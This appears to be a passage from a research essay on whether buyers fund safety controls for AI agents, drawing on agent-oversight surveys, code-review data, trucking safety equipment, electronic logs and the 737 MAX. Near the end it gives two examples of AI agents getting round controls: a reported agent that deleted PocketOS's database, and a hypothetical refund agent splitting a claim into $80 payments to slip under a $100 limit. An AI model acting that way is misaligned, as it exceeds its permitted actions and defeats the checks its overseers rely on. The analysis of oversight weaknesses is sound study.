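KPMG's *The ROI Horizon* (2026) says that requirements for human validation have nearly tripled in a year, to 63%, although KPMG's own survey for that quarter puts the figure at 57%. KPMG treats the rise as a sign of growing control, but the survey answer is ambiguous. A company that now picks this option has become more careful if it used to let its agents act unchecked, but less careful if it used to approve every action. The retailer could also pick it whether its clerk studied each refund for three minutes or glanced at it for twenty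 seconds.

The samples are also small, with 130 leaders at the end of 2025 and 204 in the second quarter of 2026, so a fall from 57% to 52% could easily be chance. The share of companies that had deployed agents fell from 42% to 26% in late 2025 and was back above 50% a quarter later. KPMG attributed the fall partly to leaders adopting a stricter idea of what an agent is. If so, this may also explain some of the changes in the oversight figures.

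In the newest of these surveys, from September 2026, KPMG found that 49% of companies had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own, up from 43% at the start of the year. It also found that 74% required a cost review before approving an AI project, up from 61% a quarter earlier. Cost reviews are therefore more common than firm limits on autonomy and seem to be spreading faster, though a company can have both, and one limit may matter more than many cost reviews.

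A choice experiment would make buyers give something up in exchange for safety, which none of these questions does. Researchers could show managers pairs of refund agents that differ in price, error rate and the strictness of their limits, and ask which they would buy. If they also varied who paid for the errors, they could estimate how much a buyer's willingness to pay for safety depends on the share of error costs it bears, which is the central quantity in the economic models. The next best evidence is how companies set up the agents they already use, since every restriction reduces their savings.

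### Limits on agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and an online survey of people who build AI agents, conducted from April to November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each; 14 had agents in full production and six had pilots. The survey had 47 questions and received 306 responses, of which the researchers kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most of the survey results cover fewer than 86 systems.

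The agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 systems with data on this, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. With a sample of 60, the 68% figure could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction, which would still leave a majority. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests for doctors looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order or the goal.

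Few teams built agents to improve safety. When Pan and colleagues asked why teams had built their agents, 80% of 66 respondents wanted higher productivity, 72% wanted to save hours of human work, and 12% wanted to reduce risk. The 12% doesn't measure how many teams cared about safety, since a team could care about it and still build the agent for other reasons.

Teams limited their agents' autonomy mainly because they couldn't otherwise get reliable behaviour. They also cited the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's plans and the need for speed as reasons for limiting the number of steps. Limiting steps improves reliability because each extra step adds another chance of error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, it will complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but fifty steps only about 61% of the time. This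 calculation is simplified, since an agent sometimes notices a mistake and recovers, and sometimes one bad step leads to several more.

The difficulty of checking an agent's work also mattered. Automatic tests can reveal many of a coding agent's faults within minutes. The team behind the insurance agent learns of a mistake much later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely. That agent maintained infrastructure and worked inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where its mistakes could do no damage, and its work had to pass rigorous automatic tests. Where checking was expensive, these teams mostly restricted the agent, whereas Catalini and colleagues worry that companies will deploy agents unchecked.

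Teams were also stricter where a failure would do them more harm. Many deployed an agent to their own employees first, because errors did less harm there and an expert was close by. Agents that dealt with outsiders had the tightest workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. One agent that investigated software faults could only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. All of this matches the optimistic prediction of how buyers will behave.

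It is less clear how much the limits protect anyone else. Interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security and relied on measures such as read-only access to provide security as a by-product. But read-only access does not stop an agent from leaking data, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

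The sample probably makes companies look more careful than they are. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and wanted to learn from successful deployments. A company whose agent had just caused an expensive accident was unlikely to volunteer. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Counting steps is also a crude way to measure risk, because an agent with broad permissions can delete a database in fewer than ten steps.

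Models have improved greatly since 2025, when the best ones these teams named were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can take about a hundred steps, rather than ten, with the same 90% chance of making no errors. The retailer could then allow ten times as many steps without caring any less about errors. A rise in step counts since 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that buyers had become careless. The risk may still grow, because an agent that goes wrong can do more before anyone checks.

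Human checks are also likely to take up more of an agent's total cost. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the wages of the experts it assisted. This is hard to reconcile with half of KPMG's respondents pulling back because of costs. Perhaps the interviewed teams had picked tasks where the experts were especially expensive, or perhaps agents that run for longer use far more computing. Where the teams are right, though, a company that wants a higher return will save much more by reducing the experts' time than by reducing its computing bill.

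### How closely people look before they approve

A limit of ten steps helps only if the person who then intervenes checks the agent's work carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they respond when a coding agent requests permission to change a file, run a command or use an outside resource. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Most were comfortable with narrow, low-risk access but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive commands and anything outside the task they had set.

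How carefully people reviewed a request depended on the consequences of the action and the importance of the task, as the review rule would predict, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. Someone with a deadline has less time to spare for each careful review, so a company can weaken its human checks by giving people less time, without changing any of its rules.

More frequent approval requests don't necessarily prevent agents from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the approvals to an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences were acceptable. The written rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, but a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Employees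 might be more careful than the participants because they could lose real money or data, though they may also face such requests every day for months. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can be a sign of fatigue, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

Experienced developers also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work, nearly all of them several times a week. The participants set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. But the code was hard to review, and some of them treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although tests cover only the faults that someone thought to look for.

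Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect, oversight". The employer may well want this, since a perfect review would use up much of the time the agent saves. Twelve of the 17 developers in the study worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents and employs the researchers. Confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced companies and expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

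In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight also gets worse with use. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work gradually lose the skill to judge it, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from older kinds of automation or from chatbots, so it doesn't show how fast the decline happens among people who supervise agents.

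They also argue that checking only an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, because the harm may come from something it did along the way. If they are right, the 52% of American companies in KPMG's survey that chose to check outputs but not each action have a large gap in their oversight. For example, a refund can be correct even though the agent opened 500 other customers' records to work it out.

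Their remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the underlying task. Each one takes paid staff time, and the benefit is hard to see in any single quarter. A buyer that already regards the reviewer as a cost to cut is unlikely to spend more on review without a strong reason, such as an expensive accident or a legal requirement. Legal requirements may have some influence. In KPMG's American survey for the second quarter, a conflict with regulatory or legal requirements was the most common trigger for overriding an AI system, at 47%.

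### Output targets and code review

Software is the best place to see whether checks weaken under pressure, because companies keep records of who reviewed what. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studies a company that publicly committed in June 2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. According to a summary by Vaughan (2026), the study's records cover 802 developers, 364 repositories and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the developers began using the coding agent Claude Code in July 2025. The records start well before the commitment, so they make it possible to compare the company before and after it.

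Even a comparison like this can miss a loss of quality. The share of changes that a company later reverses, one obvious measure, undercounts faults because a company reverses a change only after someone notices the fault, and programmers often fix a fault with a further change instead. A security hole that nobody has found would not appear in the figures. The company also used several successive generations of Claude models during the period, so improvements in the models could hide the effect of weaker checks.

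The target gives reviewers a reason to approve changes, because each one they send back holds down the number of merged changes, which the company has promised to double. Developers who write less code have more time for review, but the target does not reward them for using it that way. Other companies also push their staff to use AI. In 2025 Coinbase's chief executive fired engineers who would not use it, and nearly two-thirds of the organisations in KPMG's global survey would consider incentives for employees to use it more.

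*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides more direct evidence on review, using public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same rate as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

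That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors suitably, so it seems to come from a few prolific people rather than a general relaxation. The paper calls one group of contributors "fleet operators", which suggests that they run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of fleet operators' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Fleet operators evidently got less review than other contributors even before they had agents, perhaps because many of them run their own projects, but the fall of more than 20 points came after they had agents.

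The analysis detects AI only when the tool leaves a trace, so some of the code it counts as human must have come from AI. A formal review may also be nothing more than a click. Public code from AI developers may not resemble a bank's private software, where a fault could cost the bank a great deal. Still, the results are consistent with other work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that developers merged pull requests with an AI co-author faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than purely human ones.

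Data from Faros AI, a vendor, suggest that more output can come with more faults. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports the company's figures for 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and the median review took more than five times as long. Reviews may have taken longer because people read more carefully, or because pull requests sat in a queue. Teams that adopt AI quickly may also differ from the rest, for example by being under more pressure to deliver. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a company can push hard for output without losing quality.

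On this evidence, checks have loosened but not collapsed as agents have improved. They have loosened most among the people who automate the most, and that group is likely to grow. Companies also have a growing commercial reason to loosen them. Quartz (2026) describes a study that followed code from writing to release and found that conversational AI assistants increased the number of lines written by 741%, but the number of finished releases by only 20%. Human review is one of the stages in between, and a company that has paid for the extra code will want to know why it isn't getting more releases. It could hire more reviewers or buy better testing tools, but approving changes faster is cheaper unless something goes wrong.

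## Trucking fleets and safety equipment

Trucking companies can order new trucks with driver assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't react to an obstacle, or lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane. The equipment costs money upfront and pays off only if it prevents a crash, so it is a reasonable test of whether buyers who look for a return will pay for safety.

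Most of the people who die in truck crashes don't work for the company that owns the truck. According to *Large trucks*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of crash data, 4,354 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2023. Of these, 16% were in the truck, 65% were in passenger vehicles, and 17% were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Courts can make the trucking company pay for some of this harm, so it bears part of the cost, but well short of all of it.

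### What fleets bought

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates safety at US trucking companies, ran a campaign called Tech-Celerate Now to persuade fleets to buy this equipment voluntarily. *Accelerating the Adoption of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Staples, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys from before and after the outreach. In 2020, 200 executives and 726 drivers gave usable answers. In autumn 2021, 145 executives and 646 drivers responded. The table gives the share of executives, including safety and maintenance managers, who reported having each kind of equipment on at least three-quarters of their tractors. FMCSA counts cameras as driver assistance, although they neither brake nor steer.

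| Equipment | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Road-facing camera | 52% | 73% |
| Driver-facing camera | 24% | 30% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 23% | 28% |
| Forward collision warning | 29% | 28% |
| Lane departure warning | 21% | 27% |
| Blind spot warning | 13% | 13% |

With samples this small, the five-point rise in automatic braking could easily be chance. The rise in road-facing cameras is too large to be easily explained by chance, but it may partly reflect who took part, since different people answered each time. Drivers reported clearer gains, with automatic braking rising from 14% to 22%. All the figures are self-reported, and a fleet of ten trucks counts the same as a fleet of ten thousand, so they don't show what share of American trucks had the equipment.

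Fleets bought road-facing cameras much more quickly than automatic brakes, which protect the people in the car ahead. A camera can't stop a truck, but it can show in court that the truck driver wasn't at fault, and an accounting firm that advised the project thought cameras had already saved many companies legal costs this way. Price may explain part of the difference, since the firm put a camera system's hardware at $550 and automatic braking at $2,500.

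When Staples and colleagues asked executives what would encourage them to buy safety equipment, the top three factors were the possibility of lower insurance premiums, the purchase cost and whether drivers would accept the equipment. Demands from the companies whose freight they carry came last. Staples and colleagues also list uncertain return on investment among the main reasons for slow adoption, along with doubts about reliability, ease of use and maintenance.

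Some fleets went further and had driver assistance systems removed from the standard packages that most truck manufacturers offer. Staples and colleagues don't know how many did this, or why, and recommend further research. Bundling may be one reason, because a fleet that wants automatic braking often has to buy lane departure warning with it and feels that it is overpaying. Safe defaults, including an AI agent's default limits, protect people only if buyers keep them.

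The campaign itself seems to have changed few decisions. Only 69 executives had heard of it, and 13% of them, about nine people, said it had positively influenced a purchase. Of the 204 drivers who knew of it, 4% said the same. The nine or so executives may also have already been more interested in safety equipment than most.

### How a dollar of cameras returns $5.09

As part of the campaign, FMCSA published a guide for fleet managers with a worked example. A fleet of 20 trucks installs cameras that film both the road and the driver, at $525 per truck plus $40 a month. Together, the trucks drive 1.2 million miles and have four crashes a year, one of which injures someone. These crashes cost $585,324 a year, and the cameras are supposed to prevent 52% of them. Over five years the fleet gains $277,150 and spends $54,491, so each dollar spent returns $5.09, an ROI of 409%.

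Preventing 52% of the crashes would avoid about $304,000 a year, or $1.52 million over five years, but FMCSA counts only 18% of that as a benefit to the fleet. The guide doesn't give the intermediate steps. The fleet in the example has insurance with a $6,000 deductible, so the insurer would presumably have paid most of the rest. If so, the cameras return about $28 to the fleet and its insurer together for every dollar spent on them, and the fleet receives less than a fifth of that.

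Even $5.09 is an excellent return, but it depends heavily on two assumptions, the number of crashes and the share that the cameras prevent. Four crashes a year among 20 trucks is one crash for every five trucks. The 52% reduction is the calculator's "high" setting, and the same guide cites research in which forward collision warning and lane departure warning each reduced crashes by 14%. Cameras are a different technology and could do better or worse. The table varies both assumptions, with the benefit assumed to be proportional to the number of crashes prevented.

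| Crashes a year | 52% prevented | 26% prevented | 14% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5.09 | $2.54 | $1.37 |
| 2 | $2.54 | $1.27 | $0.68 |
| 1 | $1.27 | $0.64 | $0.34 |

Anything below $1 is a loss. A fleet with a good safety record, or a sceptical manager, could therefore use FMCSA's own method and decide against the cameras.

Some of the other inputs look wrong. In the example, a crash that only damages property costs $159,989, more than an injury crash ($105,357) or a fatal one ($107,050). Elsewhere in the guide, the median property damage crash costs $18,000 and a fatal crash more than $5 million. Using $18,000 for the three property damage crashes would cut the fleet's annual crash costs by 73%. FMCSA also enters $0 for driver training, although a camera mostly improves driving if someone watches the footage and talks to the driver about it. The accountants estimated that coaching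 costs $1,207 per truck over the life of a camera system, and adding this would lower the return to about $3.50. The 0% discount rate, which treats a dollar in five years as equal to a dollar today, has a limited effect because most of the cost is a monthly fee spread over the same five years.

FMCSA's online calculator also leaves out savings on insurance, because premiums may take years to fall after trucks become safer, and savings on litigation, because those costs vary so much. A lawsuit is the largest loss that most fleets could face. The accountants mention a Florida jury that had recently handed down the first billion-dollar verdict over a death in a truck accident.

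One return-on-investment (ROI) calculation covers automatic braking for a fleet of 50 tractors. Each system costs $2,925 with taxes, or $146,250 for the fleet, and tax deductions reduce this to $91,406. If the brakes prevent a single crash costing $117,000, the fleet is $25,594 ahead, an ROI of 28%. But the calculation compares an after-tax cost with a pre-tax benefit. A company can normally deduct its crash losses too, in which case avoiding the crash is worth only $73,125 at the same tax rate, and the fleet loses 20% of its investment.

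The savings also depend on how many crashes the fleet would have without the equipment. The accountants cite an FMCSA finding that automatic braking prevents between 16% and 53% of the crashes in which a truck hits the vehicle in front. A fleet can therefore expect to avoid one such crash only if it would otherwise have had about two to six while it owned the equipment. The calculation also assumes that the fleet, rather than its insurer, pays for the crash.

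### Why fleets held back

Serious crashes are too rare for most fleets to learn from. IIHS puts the rate for drivers of large trucks at 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At 60,000 miles per truck a year, as in FMCSA's example, a fleet of 20 trucks would have one about every 64 years, and a driver with a single truck about every 1,300 years. A fleet of 5,000 would have about four a year. Only the largest fleets could tell from their own records that automatic brakes were saving lives, and even they would struggle. Staples and colleagues asked trucking companies for crash data to compare with the equipment on their trucks. Few supplied any, partly because they couldn't connect a fall in crashes with a particular technology.

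Small companies also have less to lose. An owner with one truck and a mortgage will treat a $5 million verdict and a $50 million verdict as the same, as in Shavell's argument about injurers with few assets. Many small companies also buy their trucks second-hand, with whatever equipment the first owner ordered, and that owner had little reason to pay to prevent crashes after the sale. Adding automatic braking later is harder because truck manufacturers are often the only source, and the accountants guess that the extra labour might raise the cost from $2,500 to $3,500.

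Drivers often dislike the equipment. More than 40% of those in the second survey thought that automatic emergency braking made trucks less safe. They worried about losing control of the vehicle and about false activations, when the system brakes for something that isn't a hazard. Even if the drivers are mistaken, a fleet manager has to take their objections seriously, because equipment that makes hiring harder could cost more than it saves. FMCSA's camera example assumes a turnover rate of 100%, which means the fleet hires as many drivers in a year as it employs. Companies that deploy agents may have a similar problem with employees who find approval requests annoying, although an employee can usually click through a request, while a driver can't always override the brakes.

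Official calculations may also have used prices that no fleet could get. FMCSA's guide cites a federal estimate of $70 to $316 per vehicle for forward collision warning and automatic braking together. The accountants' figure of $2,500 for automatic braking alone came from what fleets reported paying. The federal estimate is probably closer to the cost of making the parts. Equipment whose benefits easily exceed $316 may not be worth buying at $2,500.

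Some fleets were probably right that the equipment would lose them money, so the low uptake doesn't prove that they were careless or irrational. Society would still have gained in many of those cases, because most of the benefit would have gone to the people in other vehicles and the insurers.

### Large and small fleets

Large fleets are better placed to make these decisions. They have safety managers, and enough crashes each year to compare trucks with and without a system. They also seem to follow the subject more closely. More than 60% of executives at fleets with over 1,000 trucks had heard of Tech-Celerate Now, compared with 48% of executives overall.

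But large fleets also put effort into looking safe. Companies can ask FMCSA to remove crashes that weren't their fault from their safety scores. *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge 2022) describes a study by Scott and Balthrop, which found that companies with one truck had disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%. Companies with more than 5,000 trucks had disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%, and were more likely to win. These disputes made large companies appear 25% safer than independent drivers without making the scores any better at predicting future crashes. Large companies disputed more of their crashes because safety scores matter in the markets where they compete. If buyers of AI agents compete on published incident records, a company with a legal department can likewise improve its record without improving its agents.

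A small retailer that deploys an agent is much like the owner of a single truck, and may have no one whose job is to look for failures. It does have one advantage, because the agent's vendor can pool data on failures from thousands of customers and fix the product for all of them at once, if the vendor has a reason to.

### Automatic braking in 2026

These surveys have no newer results that would show whether fleets have caught up. Trucking Dive reported in June 2026 that researchers were recruiting for a follow-up survey in the campaign's second phase.

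The federal government could require automatic braking on new heavy trucks, but it has repeatedly missed its own dates for the rule. In 2024 Fleet Maintenance expected a final rule later that year. According to *How to prepare for the FMCSA 2026 proposed safety regulations*, a guide from the truck dealer Rush Truck Centers, the date then slipped to early 2025, and the government next planned to issue a revised proposal in early 2026. In June 2026 the *Regulatory Status* page of the website Crash Proof Truck still described the rule as a proposal.

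Automatic braking has spread much further in cars than in trucks, without waiting for a rule. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to put it on nearly all the vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Buyers didn't have to calculate a return, because the equipment came with the car. However, the promise didn't require very advanced systems, and the government's stricter standard for cars has run into delays. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports a proposal to move its deadline from 2029 to 2031. Still, the comparison with trucks suggests that safety features spread faster when a few manufacturers agree to include them than when each buyer has to decide whether they are worth the money.

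### What happened when Washington required electronic logs

A rule can make every fleet adopt a control, regardless of the financial return. The United States did this in December 2017, when it began requiring nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device instead of a paper log. Federal rules limit drivers' hours because tired drivers are dangerous, but paper logs were easy to falsify. The government had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

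Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used the mandate as a natural experiment, because it affected some trucking businesses much more than others. Large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them, but most independent drivers and small companies had waited. Anything else that affected the whole industry in 2018, such as bad weather or more freight, should have shown up among the large companies too. If only the independent drivers and small companies changed, the mandate is the most likely cause.

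The devices improved compliance with limits on working hours, as the government intended. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of roadside inspections with an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement, and to 2.5% under strict enforcement from April 2018. The fall was largest among small companies, but their driving got worse. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports researchers' comparison of January to the start of September 2018 with the same months of 2017.

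| Type of company | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Roughly the same rise |
| Large companies | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, possibly chance |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The published version of the study, summarised in the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, reports a smaller but still large increase of 26% for companies with one truck. It uses four million inspections and every crash that companies had to report to the federal government over the period.

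The most likely explanation is how drivers are paid. Most long-distance drivers are paid for what they deliver or how far they drive. Suppose a driver used to drive for 12 hours at 55 miles an hour, covering 660 miles, but recorded only 11 hours. Once the device limits the driver to 11 hours, covering the same distance means averaging 60 miles an hour. Andrew Balthrop, one of the researchers, told Lockridge that a dashboard device showing 20 minutes left gives a driver every reason to rush. Criminologists call this offense displacement, meaning that people who can no longer break one rule break another.

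The rule also reduced output by a larger share at small companies than at large ones. A large company can leave a trailer at a customer's warehouse and collect it when it is full, while a small one usually has to wait for someone to load the truck, which uses up the driver's permitted hours. This may also explain why small companies hadn't bought the devices voluntarily. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, FMCSA had estimated that a device with a mobile connection would cost $419 a year and save $809 in paperwork for each driver. That estimate doesn't include the miles a driver loses by obeying the law, which for an independent driver may have been worth far more than the net saving of $390 a year.

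### How strong the evidence is

The finding about crashes is weaker than the one about hours. Scott and colleagues adjusted for the amount of freight and the numbers of registered companies and inspections. Small companies' crashes still didn't fall relative to those of large ones, and there was some sign that they had risen. But the comparison group contained only seven or eight large companies, and the data end nine months after the mandate began. If small companies rush more than large ones when freight is plentiful, the adjustments may not remove all of that effect.

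The benefit the government promised would also be hard to detect. Large trucks were involved in well over 100,000 injury or towaway crashes in 2020, so preventing 1,844 would reduce the total by only one or two per cent. The study is good evidence against a large improvement, but it can't rule out one that small. The government hasn't been able to show that the mandate worked either. FreightWaves reports that the Transportation Department told Congress it couldn't separate the effect of the devices from later changes to the hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a new database of drivers who had failed drug or alcohol tests.

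Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding about speeding but not the results on crashes. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry had dropped dramatically, based on the eight months before and after strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018.

His comparison has some problems. He compared August through March with April through November, which cover different seasons, while Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years. More than three of his "before" months also came after the mandate started. And a total for the whole industry could fall even if independent drivers were speeding more. Later federal figures don't settle the question. FreightWaves reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose slightly, from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but both years came after the mandate.

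Bryan's explanation is more persuasive than his figures. Many companies bought logging devices as part of a larger system that also reports a truck's speed to the office, and he thinks drivers slow down when they know a manager can see their speed. Independent drivers have no manager watching. Both accounts could therefore be right, since speeding may have fallen where someone monitored it and risen where the device recorded only hours for the inspectors.

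### Controls on agents with fixed output targets

A company that tightens one control on an AI agent can move the risk elsewhere in the same way. Suppose the retailer limits its agent to refunds of $100 but expects it to close as many claims as before. The agent might issue three $80 refunds for a single $240 claim, or reject large claims it would otherwise have passed to a clerk. The number of refunds over $100 would fall to zero, and a manager who watched only that number would conclude that the control had worked.

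Agents aren't paid by the mile, as truck drivers often are, but a vendor that trains an agent to complete tasks gives it a similar push. An agent that can't finish a task one way may look for another, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did. People who work with agents often have output targets too. If a software company requires a second reviewer for every change but still wants twice as many changes, programmers may combine several changes into one to spend less time waiting for review.

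A buyer can guard against this by measuring behaviour that a new control doesn't restrict, as the trucking companies did when they monitored speed as well as hours, but this works only for problems someone has anticipated. The alternative is to ask for less output when the control takes effect. In trucking, this could mean paying drivers by the hour, so that the company rather than the driver loses money when a delivery takes longer. The retailer would have to accept that its agent will close fewer claims, which is hard because it bought the agent to close more.

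## Fleet purchases of automation: the Boeing 737 MAX and driverless trucks

Automatic brakes add to a fleet's costs. A more fuel-efficient plane or a driverless truck is supposed to lower them, but a safeguard can cancel part of the saving. Airlines wanted to avoid flight simulator training, the safeguard for the Boeing 737 MAX. For the trucks of Aurora, a self-driving software developer, the safeguard was a person in the driver's seat, which the truck's manufacturer requested.

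### Why airlines wanted to avoid simulators

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes were nearly new 737 MAXs, and 346 people on board died. Much of what is public about the plane's development comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. Democratic staff wrote it without Republican staff, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, so the internal emails it reproduces are better evidence than its conclusions.

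The MAX succeeded the 737 NG, and airlines wanted their pilots to be able to fly either plane on the same day. The FAA rates how much extra training a pilot needs to switch between versions of a plane, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B requires only a lecture or a computer course with a test, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing set out to keep the MAX at Level B.

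Simulators were scarce as well as expensive. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. Training them all in pairs, in three-hour sessions, would have kept the simulator running day and night for almost nine months.

Southwest Airlines wrote its preference into a contract in December 2011, when Boeing agreed to pay it $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably, for any reason. Boeing would also reimburse training costs beyond 10 hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. The committee puts Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 34 planes already in the fleet, 246 firm orders and 115 options. Without the options, it would be $280 million.

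The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the $1 million payment would have taken about 7% or 8% of the profit on each of Southwest's planes. Boeing could have afforded that, but the larger risk was that other airlines would want compensation too. Paying $1 million on each of the roughly 5,000 MAX planes on order at the peak would have cost $5 billion. Boeing had made the same promise more widely, announcing in July 2014 that pilots with NG experience would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided.

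### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new plane, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737's wing was too low to fit them underneath, and Boeing therefore mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further and bring the plane closer to a stall, and in one required test the control column did not resist the pilot as smoothly as FAA rules specify.

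Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the side of the nose indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a low-speed stall, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

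MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. On both fatal flights a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and let the pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

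Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, and federal guidelines assume they will react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents for years but never told the FAA or the airlines, because no rule required it to.

### From the training goal to the pilots' manual

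The records link the Level B goal to MCAS several times. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was keeping pilot training at Level B, and he named the addition of MCAS among the concerns. Later that month a group of employees considered dropping the name "MCAS". The reason was recorded in Boeing's tracking database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

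According to a summary of the group's meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

On the morning of March 30, 2016, the programme's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. In August the FAA provisionally approved Level B training.

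The training goal was also a reason not to add a safety feature. Synthetic airspeed, already standard on Boeing's 787, estimates a plane's speed from other data when the usual instruments fail. In 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise Level B. According to newspaper accounts of an engineer's internal complaint, managers rejected the idea three times over cost and training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. However, the Ethiopian pilots couldn't save their plane even though they diagnosed the problem correctly.

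The Southwest contract is harder to connect to any of this. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that they had no part in the negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. They had an interest in saying so, but the 2013 records on MCAS mention training and cost in general, not Southwest. More likely, the contract and the design goal both arose because airlines everywhere preferred a plane that needed little training. According to a 2015 FAA memo, manufacturers commonly asked for minimal training because of the cost to their customers.

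| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest wanted to avoid extra training | The 2011 contract | Documented |
| The contract led Boeing to aim for Level B | Its date and the money at stake | Inferred |
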